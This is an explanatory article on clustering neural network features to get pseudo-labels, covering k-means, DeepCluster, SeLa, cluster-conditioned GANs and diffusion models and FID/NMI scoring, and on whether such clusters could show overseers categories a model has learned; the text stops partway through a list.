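# Clustering a model's learned features to find categories nobody has labelled

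## Features, clusters and pseudo-labels

Clustering means sorting items into groups by similarity, without defining the groups beforehand. In machine learning, researchers often cluster the numbers that a trained neural network computes from its inputs, rather than the inputs themselves. Inputs that the network treats as alike tend to get similar numbers and so fall into the same group. The group's index can then serve as a label without human annotation. Engineers first used such labels to train networks that recognise images, and later to steer networks that generate them. More speculatively, the groups might include categories that a network has learned to tell apart but that its overseers, the people who check what it has learned and how it behaves, have never named.

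### From an input to a feature vector

A neural network passes an input through a series of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The lists inside the network are its activations. At any one layer, every input gets a list of the same length, called its feature vector, which can be pictured as a point in that layer's feature space. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) describes an image network that gives each image 4,096 numbers, up from 1,536 in its predecessor, DINOv2. Two photographs of the same kind of dog may differ in almost every pixel and still have vectors that are close together, meaning that the straight-line distance or the angle between them is small.

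Training determines which points end up close together. In supervised training, people label the examples and the network learns to separate those with different labels. Self-supervised training replaces the labels with a task that an algorithm can construct from the raw data. *Using Deep Learning Models Pretrained by Self-Supervised Learning for Protein Localization* (2026) describes one such task, DINO. The algorithm makes several altered views of one image, for instance by cropping it. It feeds the views to two copies of the network, a student and a teacher, where the teacher is a running average of earlier versions of the student. It then adjusts the student so that its output on one view matches the teacher's output on another. This rewards the student for keeping what the views share and discarding what the alterations changed. *From Alignment to Prediction* (2026) describes other methods,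 which hide part of the input and train the network to reconstruct the hidden part or predict feature vectors for it.

Even without labels, people partly decide which images count as alike, because they choose the alterations. If training includes random colour changes, it does little to separate two groups of images that differ only in colour. If the vectors lose that distinction, no clustering algorithm can recover it from them.

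### k-means, step by step

The usual way to group the vectors is k-means. The user chooses the number of clusters, k, and the algorithm then does the following:

1. Pick k starting centres, for example k of the data points at random.
2. Assign each point to its nearest centre.
3. Move each centre to the average of the points now assigned to it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no point changes cluster.

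The result is a partition, a division of all the inputs into non-overlapping clusters. The quantity that these steps drive down is the residual sum of squares, the total squared distance of the points from their centres:

RSS = Σₖ Σₓ ‖x − μₖ‖²

Here μₖ is the centre of cluster k, and the inner sum runs over the points x in that cluster. In a small example, the feature vectors of six inputs are the single numbers 1, 2, 3, 8, 9 and 10. There are k = 2 clusters, and the starting centres, 1 and 2, are a poor choice.

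| Step | Centres | Clusters | RSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assign | 1 and 2 | {1}, {2, 3, 8, 9, 10} | 150 |
| Average | 1 and 6.4 | {1}, {2, 3, 8, 9, 10} | 53.2 |
| Assign | 1 and 6.4 | {1, 2, 3}, {8, 9, 10} | 27.28 |
| Average | 2 and 9 | {1, 2, 3}, {8, 9, 10} | 4 |

Another round of assignment changes nothing, so the algorithm stops. The sum of squared distances fell at every step, and it can never rise. The online textbook chapter from Stanford NLP proves this by showing that moving a point to a nearer centre cannot increase its distance, and that a cluster's average minimises the sum of squared distances to the points in that cluster. There are only finitely many partitions, so the algorithm must end.

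K-means may stop at a partition that isn't the best one, though. For example, the points (0, 0), (0, 1), (4, 0) and (4, 1) are the corners of a wide rectangle. The natural clusters are the left pair and the right pair, which give an RSS of 1. But if both starting centres lie on the left side, one at the bottom and one at the top, k-means groups the bottom two corners together and the top two together, with an RSS of 16. Every point is then nearest to its own centre, so the algorithm stops. The standard remedy is to run it from many sets of starting centres and keep the partition with the lowest RSS. That helps with bad starts, but the objective still favours spherical clusters, so k-means is liable to split a long or curved group into pieces.

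Two other families of algorithm avoid some of this. Hierarchical clustering usually starts with every point as its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two closest clusters, which produces a tree that the user can cut at any level. Density-based clustering looks for regions of any shape where points are close together, and can leave stray points unassigned. k-means has stayed popular largely because its running time grows only in proportion to the number of points. Siméoni and colleagues ran it on about 17 billion Instagram images in five stacked levels, from 200 million clusters at the bottom to 25,000 at the top, to draw a balanced training set of 1.7 billion images.

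### Labels from the network itself

A pseudo-label is a label assigned by an algorithm rather than an annotator. The term goes back to Lee (2013), *Pseudo-Label*, which used images of handwritten digits. People had defined the ten categories, but only a few of the images were labelled. Lee trained a network on its own most probable guess for each unlabelled image as if that guess were true, giving the guesses more weight as training went on. This reduced the error rate from 21.9% to 16.2% with 100 labelled images, and from 8.6% to 5.0% with 600. Lee attributed the improvement to the method pushing the boundaries between classes into sparse regions of the data, which relies on the classes being clumps with gaps between them.

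*Deep Clustering for Unsupervised Learning of Visual Features* (Caron, Bojanowski and colleagues, 2018) also drops the human categories. Its method, DeepCluster, starts with an untrained network. Features from random weights still carry some information, and a classifier trained on them reaches 12% accuracy on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, where chance is 0.1%. DeepCluster runs k-means on these features, trains the network to predict each image's cluster number, then computes new features and clusters again. It repeats this cycle for hundreds of passes through the data.

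This could fail because the network helps produce the labels it is trained to predict. If the labels are free to change during training, the easiest solution is to give every input the same label, which the network can then predict perfectly without learning anything. k-means doesn't prevent this if the features can change too, because mapping every input to one point and placing all the centres there makes the RSS zero. *A Minimal Model of Representation Collapse* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) defines collapse as the state in which distinct inputs become indistinguishable in feature space.

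DeepCluster has two safeguards against putting every image in one cluster. When a cluster becomes empty, the algorithm picks a non-empty one at random, makes a slightly shifted copy of its centre, and divides its members between the two. During training, it samples images evenly across clusters so that a few very large ones cannot dominate what the network learns. In *Self-labelling via simultaneous clustering and representation learning*, Asano, Rupprecht and Vedaldi (2019) also attributed DeepCluster's success to its alternation between clustering and training. K-means runs on fixed features, so the centres have to spread out to cover them. The network then trains on fixed labels, which tends to push the clusters apart. The one-cluster solution still exists, but DeepCluster usually avoids it.

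SeLa, a method by Asano and colleagues, prevents all the images from ending up in one cluster by requiring each of the K clusters to contain N/K of the N images. Suppose there are four images and two labels, A and B, and the network gives label A a probability of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 for the four images. Without the equal-size rule, all four would get A. With it, the first two get A and the last two get B, because that balanced assignment best fits the network's probabilities. Finding such an assignment for a million images and thousands of labels is an optimal transport problem, like shipping goods from sources to destinations of fixed capacity at the lowest total cost. SeLa solves it approximately with the Sinkhorn-Knopp algorithm, which alternately rescales the rows and columns of the probability table until both have the required totals. This took about two minutes on ImageNet.

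In the toy example, the network favoured A for the last two images, but the equal-size rule overrode it. Real categories differ in size, so a method that requires equal clusters will split the common ones or add images from other categories to the rare ones. The resulting clusters can be useful for training and still be a mediocre list of categories. *Measuring the Interpretability of Unsupervised Representations via Quantized Reverse Probing* (2022) reports that the constraint weakens SeLa's own labels, but that running ordinary k-means afterwards on SeLa's learned features gives stronger clusters.

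Both methods have been superseded, but later ones still use the balancing trick. SwAV (2020) spread the images evenly over a set of "prototypes", learnable vectors that act as cluster centres, and DINOv3 uses the same Sinkhorn-Knopp step. Collapse also still happens, in a milder form. In *Why Prototypes Collapse* (2025), Arteaga, Aasan and colleagues counted how many of a trained network's prototypes were distinct, treating any two within about 13 degrees of each other as the same. Of DINO's 60,000 prototypes, only 908 were distinct, so the nominal number of clusters in such a system can be more than sixty times the number of different things it distinguishes. They traced the problem to training the prototypes and the network on one shared loss, and it went away when they trained the two separately.

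### Scoring clusters and generated images

When human labels exist, one can ask how well the clusters agree with them. Purity is the simplest score. Give each cluster the class that is most common in it, and count the share of items that this gets right:

purity = (1/N) Σₖ maxⱼ |ωₖ ∩ cⱼ|

where ωₖ is the set of items in cluster k, cⱼ the set of items in class j, and N the number of items. Stanford NLP's *Evaluation of clustering* works through a case with 17 items in three clusters, whose largest classes have 5, 4 and 3 members. The purity is (5 + 4 + 3)/17, or 0.71. The flaw is that small clusters are pure almost by default, and if every item has its own cluster, purity is exactly 1.

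Normalised mutual information, NMI, corrects for this:

NMI = I(Ω; C) / ½[H(Ω) + H(C)]

I(Ω; C) = Σₖ Σⱼ P(ωₖ ∩ cⱼ) log [P(ωₖ ∩ cⱼ) / (P(ωₖ) P(cⱼ))]

The mutual information I measures how much knowing an item's cluster reduces uncertainty about its class. H is entropy, which tends to grow with the number of groups, so dividing by it penalises needless splitting. The score runs from 0 to 1, and the 17-item example scores 0.36. Caron and colleagues divide by the square root of H(Ω)H(C) instead, so figures from different papers are not always comparable. They also used NMI to compare DeepCluster's partitions from one pass to the next. The score levelled off below 0.8, which means that many images kept changing cluster even late in training.

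Purity and NMI can both be low for clusters that perfectly match a category the annotators didn't label. Suppose a dataset has 100 cats and 100 dogs, labelled by species, with half of each photographed indoors. Clusters that perfectly separate cats from dogs get a purity of 1 and an NMI of 1. Clusters that perfectly separate indoor from outdoor pictures get a purity of 0.5 and an NMI of 0, about the same as random assignment.

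Generative models produce new images from random numbers. A conditional generative model also takes a conditioning signal, which specifies what kind of image to make. During training, each real image is paired with its signal, normally a human-assigned class label or a caption. *Diverse Image Generation via Self-Conditioned GANs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) used a k-means cluster number instead. *Rethinking cluster-conditioned diffusion models for label-free image synthesis* (Adaloglou, Michels and colleagues, 2024) did the same for diffusion models, which build an image by removing noise in steps. In both cases, image quality was higher than in models with no signal.

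"Quality" there mostly means the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, which Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, introduced. One runs a set of real images and a set of generated ones (50,000 in the original work) through Inception-v3, a network trained to classify ImageNet photographs, and takes the feature vectors from a late layer. For each set one computes the mean vector m and the covariance matrix C, which records how the features vary together. Then

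FID = ‖m₁ − m₂‖² + Tr(C₁ + C₂ − 2(C₁C₂)^½)

where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Lower is better. Heusel and colleagues checked that the score rises as one adds more blur, noise or black rectangles to photographs of faces.

The FID formula gives the exact distance between two Gaussian distributions (multidimensional bell curves), but real features are not Gaussian. *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (2026) cites a 2023 finding that Inception features also match human judgements of modern generators poorly, and that DINOv2 features match them better. FID is still the standard measure, according to *Evaluating Synthetic Skin Lesion Images for Classifier Training* (2026). It compares whole sets of images, so it does not assess individual clusters.

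### The argument for clustering as a way to find unnamed categories

The hope that clustering will show overseers what a model has learned and they have missed depends on four premises.

1. The model represents the category: its activations carry the distinction, and its later computation uses it.
2. Represented categories appear as separated groups in feature space.
3. The clustering algorithm picks out those groups and not others.
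4. An overseer shown a group can recognise what it is.

If all four hold, someone who clusters a model's activations and looks through the groups will find the categories the model uses, including any nobody has named.

None of the four follows from the others. Activations can carry a distinction that nothing later in the network depends on, such as which camera took a photograph. A model can also use a distinction that doesn't separate inputs into groups. For instance, it can place inputs along a continuous scale, in which case any boundary between clusters comes from the clustering algorithm. Where clear groups do exist, k-means can still cut across them, as it did with the four corners of the rectangle. It also returns k clusters when the points form no groups.

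Recognition is the hardest premise to check with the scores above, because purity and NMI both compare clusters against human labels, and an unnamed category has none. The overseer has only the examples in the cluster, and people are good at finding something that examples have in common, whether or not it is the reason they were grouped together.

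## How a cluster index works as a conditioning signal

A cluster index is an arbitrary number that doesn't describe what the images in the cluster have in common. Swapping the numbers 17 and 412 throughout a dataset would make no difference to a model trained on it. Yet image generators that receive a cluster index usually produce better images than generators that receive only random numbers. The main experiments on this effect date from 2020 to 2023. Newer systems have better scores, but the older experiments are still useful for understanding why the index helps, because some of them compared real clusters with random ones.

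The model never does arithmetic on the number. It holds a table with one learned vector, called an embedding, for each cluster, and the index picks out a row. Training adjusts the embedding of cluster 17 only on images from cluster 17, while all the clusters share the rest of the network's weights. To generate an image, the user draws an index at random, giving each cluster a chance in proportion to its size, and then generates an image for that index:

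p(x) = Σ_c p(c) p(x|c)

Here p(c) is the cluster's share of the data, and p(x|c) is the model's distribution of images for cluster index c. Together they give a generator for the whole dataset, and nobody needs to know what the clusters contain.

### Why dividing the data helps

Bao, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Why Are Conditional Generative Models Better Than Unconditional Ones?*, gave a formal explanation for a known gap. On ImageNet at 256×256 pixels, an earlier diffusion model had an FID of 10.94 with human class labels and 26.21 without them. They argued that a network with an index can behave like several models, one per group, so it can produce a wider range of distributions. They also argued that each group is easier to fit because it is simpler than the whole dataset.

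Write q(x) for the distribution of the real data and q(x|c) for the distribution within cluster c. The model's distribution is p_θ,E(x), where θ stands for the shared weights and E for the embedding. D measures how badly a model's distribution fits the data. An unconditional model has one embedding for everything. Proposition 1 of the paper assumes that, for every θ and every c,

min_E D(q(x|c) ‖ p_θ,E(x)) < min_E D(q(x) ‖ p_θ,E(x))

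and concludes that

D(q(x) ‖ p_cond(x)) < D(q(x) ‖ p_uncond(x))

where p_cond is the best conditional model, with its clusters mixed in the right proportions, and p_uncond is the best unconditional one. In words: suppose that, whatever the shared weights are, adjusting the embedding alone can fit any single cluster better than it can fit the whole dataset. Then the best model with an index also fits the whole dataset better than the best model without one.

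To prove this, we start with the shared weights of the best unconditional model and give each cluster its own embedding. By assumption, the model now fits every cluster better than it fit the whole dataset, so the average misfit over the clusters is lower. Retraining the shared weights for the clusters can only lower that average further. If D is convex, as the usual choice (the Kullback-Leibler divergence) is, mixing the clusters back together cannot raise the misfit above the average.

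The proposition assumes much of what it concludes, but it does show that the labels don't have to mean anything, as long as each group is easier to fit than the whole dataset. Bao and colleagues concede that this condition is generally hard to verify for real data, but they mention that it is easy to verify for data from a mixture of Gaussians.

Suppose equal numbers of points come from two Gaussians with variance 1, one centred at −3 and the other at +3. The model can produce only a single Gaussian, and the embedding sets its mean and variance. Without an index, the best fit has the overall mean, 0, and the overall variance, 10 (1 within each half, plus 3² for the distance of the halves from the middle). One can measure the cost of a fit as the average negative log density per point, in nats, the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms:

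- One Gaussian: ½ ln(2πe × 10) ≈ 2.57 nats per point
- Two Gaussians, picked by cluster index: ½ ln(2πe) + ln 2 ≈ 1.42 + 0.69 = 2.11 nats per point

The ln 2 is the information needed to specify the index, which picks one of two equally likely clusters. Even with this term included, the two Gaussians fit the data better than the single one, because the single one peaks at 0, where there is almost no data.

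If the two labels are instead assigned by coin flip, each covers about half of the left-hand points and half of the right-hand ones. The best Gaussian for either label is then still the one with mean 0 and variance 10, so mixing the two gives the same distribution and the loss stays at 2.57. The correct labels would not help a more flexible model that could produce two humps without them, because it would have no misfit left to remove. The benefit of an index therefore depends on the model as well as on the partition.

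Real diffusion networks have limits of this kind. In *Compositional Discrete Latent Code for High Fidelity, Productive Diffusion Models*, Lavoie, Noukhovitch and Courville (2025) trained small diffusion networks on points from Gaussians arranged in a square grid. With the network size and training budget fixed, the unconditional network's fit quickly got worse as they added Gaussians. Networks that received the index of the right Gaussian kept fitting well, and an index inferred from the data by a clustering method worked nearly as well as the true one. The index makes the task easier because the network only has to learn to move noisy points roughly straight towards one centre, rather than along more complicated paths. Theorists still use the same simplification. *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026) models unconditional generation as a single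 Gaussian and conditional generation as a mixture, partly because unconditional models produce far worse images.

For real images, Bao and colleagues trained an encoder (a network that turns images into feature vectors) on the unlabelled images, ran k-means on its features, and trained a diffusion model with each image's cluster number as the signal. On ImageNet at 64×64 pixels, the FID was 6.44 without a signal, 3.94 with 1,000 clusters and 3.08 with the true labels, so the clusters closed about three quarters of the gap. On CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs in ten classes, the FID was 2.72 without a signal, 2.23 with ten clusters and 2.24 with the true labels. They reported the best score from each training run, so I wouldn't treat a difference of 0.01 as meaningful.

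Clusters also helped on two datasets without class labels for comparison. The FID fell from 2.14 to 1.91 on faces with ten clusters, and from 2.69 to 2.25 on bedrooms with 100 clusters.

Clustering the raw pixels instead of the encoder's features worked much worse. Bao and colleagues found objects of many different classes in a single pixel cluster, so the model still has to fit a complicated distribution within each cluster. Images in a pixel cluster do resemble each other pixel by pixel, but this kind of resemblance doesn't simplify the generator's task much.

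### Clustering a discriminator's features

Two years earlier, Liu and colleagues had obtained their clusters without a separate encoder. They used generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator turns random numbers into images and a discriminator scores how real an image looks. Training adjusts the discriminator to score real images above generated ones, and the generator to raise the scores of its own images. A common failure is mode collapse, where the generator produces only some of the kinds of image in the data. Class labels reduce mode collapse because the generator then has to match the real images of each class separately.

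Their self-conditioned GAN makes its own labels as follows:

1. Run a sample of real images through the discriminator, which starts with random weights, and cluster the features from its last hidden layer with k-means. The default is k = 100.
2. Train the GAN with the cluster numbers in place of class labels. The discriminator has one output per cluster, and only the output for the current index counts.
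3. After a set number of training steps (25,000 on CIFAR-10 and 75,000 on ImageNet), compute new features and cluster again, starting k-means from the old clusters' average positions in the new feature space.
4. Renumber the new clusters to match the old ones as closely as possible, and go back to step 2.

The renumbering matters because the numbers are arbitrary. Suppose cluster 1 contains images a, b and c, cluster 2 contains d and e, and reclustering gives {c, d, e} and {a, b}. If {c, d, e} becomes cluster 1, every image except c changes number, and the generator has to relearn almost everything. If {a, b} becomes cluster 1, only c changes. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assignment problems, finds the numbering with the fewest changes. When Liu and colleagues left out both this step and the warm start in step 3, the FID on CIFAR-10 rose from 18.03 to 25.38, and the NMI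 between successive partitions fell from 0.74 to 0.55.

They also trained GANs with no labels, with random labels and with true labels:

| Dataset | No labels | Random labels | Clusters | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 28.08 | 29.04 | 18.03 | 23.56 |
| Places365 (scenes) | 14.21 | 14.20 | 9.56 | 8.12 |
| ImageNet | 54.17 | 56.03 | 40.30 | 35.14 |

The random-label column rules out the possibility that the images improved only because conditioning adds parts to both networks. A GAN conditioned on random labels has the same extra parts, but on all three datasets it did about as badly as one with no labels. The same happened on a synthetic dataset of 25 Gaussians in a grid, where on average the plain GAN covered about 17 Gaussians, the random-label GAN 16, and the self-conditioned GAN all 25.

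On CIFAR-10, the clusters did better than the true labels, but only for some values of k. The FID was 32.55 with 10 clusters, 19.21 with 25, 18.03 with 100, 18.49 with 250 and 20.76 with 1,000. CIFAR-10 has ten human classes, but ten clusters did worse than no labels. Bao and colleagues, who clustered better features and used a stronger generator, got their best CIFAR-10 result with ten clusters. The k with the lowest FID varies with the features and the generator, so it can't be taken as the number of categories in the data.

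The clusters that improved the images also matched the human classes poorly. On ImageNet, their NMI with the 1,000 classes was 0.17, against 0.007 for a random partition. With 100 clusters the score couldn't have reached 1, but it could have reached 0.8 if each cluster had consisted of ten whole classes. Liu and colleagues attributed the low score partly to the many clusters that grouped people or animals, neither of which is a single class in ImageNet. This is a modest version of what an overseer would hope for, since the clusters followed categories that were missing from the label set but already had ordinary names.

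Georgopoulos, Oldfield and colleagues were less impressed with the discriminator's features. In *Cluster-guided Image Synthesis with Unconditional Models*, they trained the self-conditioned GAN on portraits of celebrities. With two clusters, it mostly separated women from men, but the split was mixed up with the direction of the face. With four, they could see no clear attribute except that one cluster had dark backgrounds.

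Noroozi (2020), in *Self-labeled Conditional GANs*, argued that a discriminator isn't necessarily a good feature extractor and added a third network to assign the clusters. This network and the generator train together so that the discriminator can't tell real images paired with their assigned clusters from generated images paired with their indices. Random cluster assignments would also achieve this if the generator ignored its index, so Noroozi penalised the generator whenever the clustering network failed to recover the index from the generated image. On ImageNet at 64×64 pixels, using 1,000 clusters lowered the FID from 28.69 to 19.24, still far from the 10.84 achieved with true labels.

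### Guidance with cluster numbers

In a diffusion model, users can also turn up the influence of the index. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Guided Diffusion Models*, did this with clusters, using a technique called classifier-free guidance. At step t of generation, the network estimates the noise ε in the current image x_t. During training, the cluster index c is randomly left out part of the time, so the same network learns to make the estimate with and without it. Generation then combines the two estimates:

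ε̃(x_t, t; c, w) = (1 − w) ε(x_t, t) + w ε(x_t, t; c)

The guidance strength is w. At w = 0 the index has no effect, and at w = 1 the formula gives plain conditioning. Above 1, it amplifies the difference the index makes. If the noise estimate for one pixel is 0.20 without the index and 0.30 with it, then w = 2 gives 0.40. This suggests why guidance needs a good partition. If the index had no bearing on the image, the two estimates would be nearly equal and raising w would change little.

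The clusters came from k-means on the features of a DINO encoder. To choose the number of clusters, Hu and colleagues tried 1 to 10,000 on ImageNet at 32×32 pixels, with short training runs. The FID improved steadily up to 5,000 clusters, then got worse. With 1,000 clusters it was close to the 17.9 obtained with the 1,000 human classes, and with 5,000 it was better, at 16.4. They guess that the FID then worsens because very fine clusters reflect peculiarities of the dataset rather than general concepts.

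The clusters' lead over human labels grew with longer training. At 32×32 pixels, the FID was 7.3 with clusters, 9.2 with human labels and 14.3 without guidance. At 64×64, the figures were 12.1, 16.8 and 36.1. Hu and colleagues suggest that the human taxonomy may be a poor fit for training generators, and that the clusters follow visual similarity more closely. That could well be true, but the advantage in the sweep appeared only with five times as many clusters as classes, so the comparison changes both the number of groups and their kind.

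In their best control, they made 400 clusters on CIFAR-100, a dataset like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes, and shuffled the cluster labels of 25% to 100% of the images before training. Shuffling keeps the number and sizes of the clusters the same and changes only which images belong together. The FID got steadily worse as the shuffled share grew, but correct labels for only part of the dataset still gave some improvement. This gradual decline is stronger evidence that the grouping matters than a single comparison with random labels would be.

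Random labels can also do harm when data is limited. Proposition 1 assumes unlimited data, but splitting a finite dataset by label leaves the model fewer examples to learn from for each label. Gu, Du and colleagues (2023), in *On Memorization in Diffusion Models*, trained diffusion models on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. They counted a generated image as a copy if its distance to the nearest training image was less than a third of its distance to the second nearest. They found no copies without labels, but conditioning on random labels could raise the share of copies above 65%. *Beyond Sample Copying* (2026) reports a similar trend for real clusters of DINOv2 features, where memorisation was stronger when the partition was finer.

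Gu and colleagues point out that a model which copies much of its training data gets a nearly optimal FID. A good FID with thousands of clusters is therefore weak evidence unless someone has also checked for copying. Hu and colleagues looked up the nearest real images to their model's samples and concluded that it also produced new images.

### Whose categories the clusters are

Bao and colleagues, and Hu and colleagues in their 2022 paper, clustered features from an encoder separate from the generator. The clusters therefore depend on the choice of encoder, not on the generator. Using 10,000 clusters for each encoder, Hu and colleagues got an FID of 19.35 with features from DINO, 23.16 with SimCLR and 32.58 with MAE, all self-supervised encoders.

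Borrowed clusters are evidence about the encoder. The generator learns to produce different images for different indices only because its training data already contain the distinction, so its success doesn't show that it would have made that distinction on its own.

Hu and colleagues also clustered photographs of churches. Some clusters had simple descriptions, such as pictures taken at night or distant views that include the city. The researchers remarked that others capture visual concepts that are hard to put into everyday language. Those might be the sort of category an overseer is looking for, but they would be DINO's categories, which are easy to mistake for the diffusion model's. They would reveal nothing about what the diffusion model had learned on its own.

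To learn about a generator, one has to cluster its own activations. Georgopoulos and colleagues did this in 2022 with pretrained GANs. They ran random inputs through the first few layers, grouped the activations with k-means, and looked at the images from each cluster. In a generator of faces, with two clusters per layer, the first layer separated women from men, while later layers separated faces by geometry and colour. They then trained a small network for each cluster to produce inputs whose activations fall in that cluster, which let them request images from a chosen cluster. A commercial face classifier labelled 100% of the requested female faces as female, and 95% of the faces requested to look to the right as doing so.

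Because nobody retrained the generator, these clusters reflect distinctions it already made. The later layers build the image from the clustered activations, so these distinctions can affect the output. But the attributes were often tangled. Bald people were always male, for instance, and hair tone varied with the background. The result also depended on k, which Georgopoulos and colleagues chose by hand. They propose the method as a "semantic debugging tool" for finding a generator's biases. It could in principle find an unnamed category, but their test couldn't have confirmed one because it covered only attributes that already had a classifier.

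Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Guided Diffusion from Self-Supervised Diffusion Features*, tried the same idea on diffusion models. A diffusion model has no single feature space, because its activations depend on the layer and on how much noise the image contains. Clusters agreed best with the human classes when the features came from the tenth of 21 layers, with a small amount of noise. On a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes, they compared clusters from several sources as conditioning signals:

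| Conditioning signal | FID |
|---|---|
| None | 45.1 |
| Clusters from an already trained diffusion model | 35.8 |
| Clusters formed while the diffusion model trains | 36.0 |
| Human classes | 34.4 |
| Clusters from DINO | 32.0 |

The model's own clusters were nearly as useful as human classes here, but on the full ImageNet they did much worse, with an FID of 29.8 against 19.1 for human classes. The model that supplied the features for the second row had been trained with classifier-free guidance, which requires a conditioning signal. If that signal was the human class labels, the clusters may partly reflect them.

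The method in the third row avoids this problem by starting from scratch. For the first half of training, the model learns to generate without an index while a second objective sorts its features into equal-sized clusters, using the same Sinkhorn-Knopp step as SeLa. In the second half, the model is also conditioned on the cluster assignments. But the clustering objective trains part of the network to form these clusters, so the procedure helps create the categories it finds. Something similar happens in the self-conditioned GAN. Its first partition comes from random weights, and every later one comes from a discriminator that has already trained on the earlier partitions. Its clusters also describe the discriminator rather than the generator, which is the network that makes the images.

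Researchers are still moving towards joint training. *From Pixels, Without Pre-training* (2026) describes a diffusion model that learns its conditioning representations from scratch, in one network and one training stage, with no labels or borrowed encoder. The representations are therefore clearly the model's own, but joint training makes it harder to tell which distinctions the model would have learned from generating images alone. Clustering the features of a finished model that never received cluster numbers, as Georgopoulos and colleagues did with their face generators, is a cleaner way to test that.

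## What better generation does and does not show about the clusters

A generator produces better images when it is given clusters of good features, but not when it is given random labels. This improvement does not show that the clusters are real categories. In 2024, Adaloglou and colleagues varied the partition while keeping the generator the same, and found no significant link between how closely the partition matched real categories and how good the images were.

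### One generator, many groupings

They trained EDM, a diffusion model, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and FFHQ, a set of 70,000 portrait photographs without class labels. They grouped features from a pretrained encoder, usually DINO, using either k-means or TEMI, a method three of them had helped develop a year earlier.

TEMI works from neighbours rather than centres. For each image, it finds the 50 images with the most similar feature vectors. It then trains a small network to assign clusters so that an image and its neighbours end up in the same one. As in DINO, the network has a student and a teacher copy. Leaving out some weighting, the loss for an image x and a neighbour x′ is

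loss = −log Σ_c [q_s(c|x) q_t(c|x′)]^γ / q(c)

Here q_s(c|x) is the student's probability that the image belongs to cluster c, q_t(c|x′) is the teacher's probability for the neighbour, and q(c) is the share of all images in that cluster. If there are k clusters of equal size and the network confidently puts both images in the same one, the sum is k and the loss is −log k. If every image goes into one cluster, the sum is 1 and the loss is 0, which is worse. The loss therefore favours many clusters of similar size, as long as neighbours stay together. The exponent γ controls the strength of this preference. At 0.6, the main setting, the clusters come out nearly equal, while at 1 many of them stay empty. k-means fills all k clusters but makes them very unequal.

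With a well-chosen number of clusters, both methods did at least as well as human labels. On CIFAR-10, the FID was 2.07 without a signal, 1.81 with the ten human classes, 1.69 with 100 k-means clusters and 1.67 with 100 TEMI clusters. On CIFAR-100, it was 3.41 without a signal, 2.21 with the human classes, 2.21 with 200 k-means clusters and 2.17 with 200 TEMI clusters. This comparison favours the clusters somewhat, because Adaloglou and colleagues used FID to choose the number of clusters, while the number of human classes was fixed.

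TEMI's clusters agree better with the human classes than k-means clusters do. On CIFAR-100, TEMI scored 72.3 out of 100 and k-means 67.6 on a version of NMI that corrects for chance agreement. Yet their FIDs were almost the same. Cluster size explains part of this difference between the two measures. The human classes in CIFAR-100 are all equally large, so unequal clusters lower k-means's NMI score. They do little harm to generation if each cluster is sampled as often as it occurs in the data. When Adaloglou and colleagues instead sampled all the k-means clusters equally often, the FID rose from 2.21 to 2.60.

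CIFAR-100 has two sets of human labels, 100 classes and 20 broader superclasses, so they could also compare groupings with the same number of groups. As a fourth grouping, they used CLIP, a network trained on images with captions, to give each image the class name that fitted it best. The FIDs, from shorter training runs, were:

| Number of groups | TEMI | k-means | Human labels | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
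| 20 | 2.93 | 3.09 | 3.10 | 3.38 |
| 100 | 2.37 | 2.41 | 2.41 | 2.42 |
| 200 | 2.31 | 2.36 | – | – |

With 100 groups, it hardly mattered who or what did the grouping. The number of groups mattered much more, and going from 20 to 100 lowered the FID by between 0.56 and 0.96. The method did matter with 20 groups, where TEMI's FID was 0.45 lower than CLIP's. The claim that generation is "mostly invariant to the grouping method" therefore holds better for fine partitions than for coarse ones.

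They also kept the clustering method the same and changed the features, training DINO for another 15 passes on the unlabelled CIFAR images to adapt it to them. On CIFAR-100, agreement with the human classes rose from 72.3 to 78.2, but the FID, where lower is better, went from 2.31 to 2.39. On CIFAR-10, agreement rose from 60.6 to 63.4 and the FID barely moved, from 1.73 to 1.74. A version of the FID that uses DINOv2 features instead of Inception features hardly changed either, so the result doesn't seem to come from a quirk of Inception. An FID difference of 0.08 is too small to show that the adapted clusters were worse for generation. But if the clusters helped the generator because they matched human categories, a gain of six points should have produced some improvement.

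### The disagreement with Hu and colleagues

Hu and colleagues had come to a different conclusion in their 2022 work on guidance. They plotted the NMI of clusters from several encoders against the FID of the resulting images. A higher NMI went with a lower FID among self-supervised encoders, and they predicted that progress in self-supervised learning would carry over to generation. They found no such relation among encoders trained on human labels.

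The choice of encoders could explain much of the difference. Hu and colleagues included weak ones, such as MAE, whose clusters gave by far the worst images. Adaloglou and colleagues compared only strong encoders. On CIFAR-10 with 100 clusters, the clusters' agreement with human classes ranged only from 59.3 to 64.7. If better features help only up to a point, a trend would appear in the first comparison but not in the second.

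Li, Katabi and He (2023), in *Return of Unconditional Generation*, saw this kind of levelling-off in a related system that conditions on feature vectors. They compared three sizes of one encoder and measured how accurately a simple classifier could read ImageNet classes from its features. Moving from the small encoder to the medium one raised accuracy from 73.2% to 76.7% and lowered the FID from 5.77 to 5.07. The large encoder raised accuracy to 77.6%, but the FID barely changed, at 5.06.

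The two groups also used different data and different numbers of clusters. Hu and colleagues made 10,000 clusters on ImageNet, which has far more classes than either CIFAR dataset, and neither group repeated the other's experiment. I think the adaptation test is better evidence than a plot across encoders on whether agreement with labels causes better images, because the test changes one encoder, while the encoders in a plot differ in many ways. But the test covers only DINO and two small datasets.

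The disagreement matters less to an overseer than it might seem. Even if Hu and colleagues are right about the overall trend, their encoders trained on human labels gave worse images than DINO. An overseer can use the FID to detect a very bad partition, but not to tell which of two decent ones is closer to human categories.

### How many clusters, and what is in them

Finding the number of clusters with the lowest FID normally means training a generator for each candidate, which is expensive. Adaloglou and colleagues propose a cheaper way to limit the search:

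1. Run TEMI with γ = 0.6 and some number of clusters C.
2. Compute the share of clusters that contain at least one image.
3. Double C until this share falls to 0.96 or below, for example when 40 of 1,000 clusters are empty.
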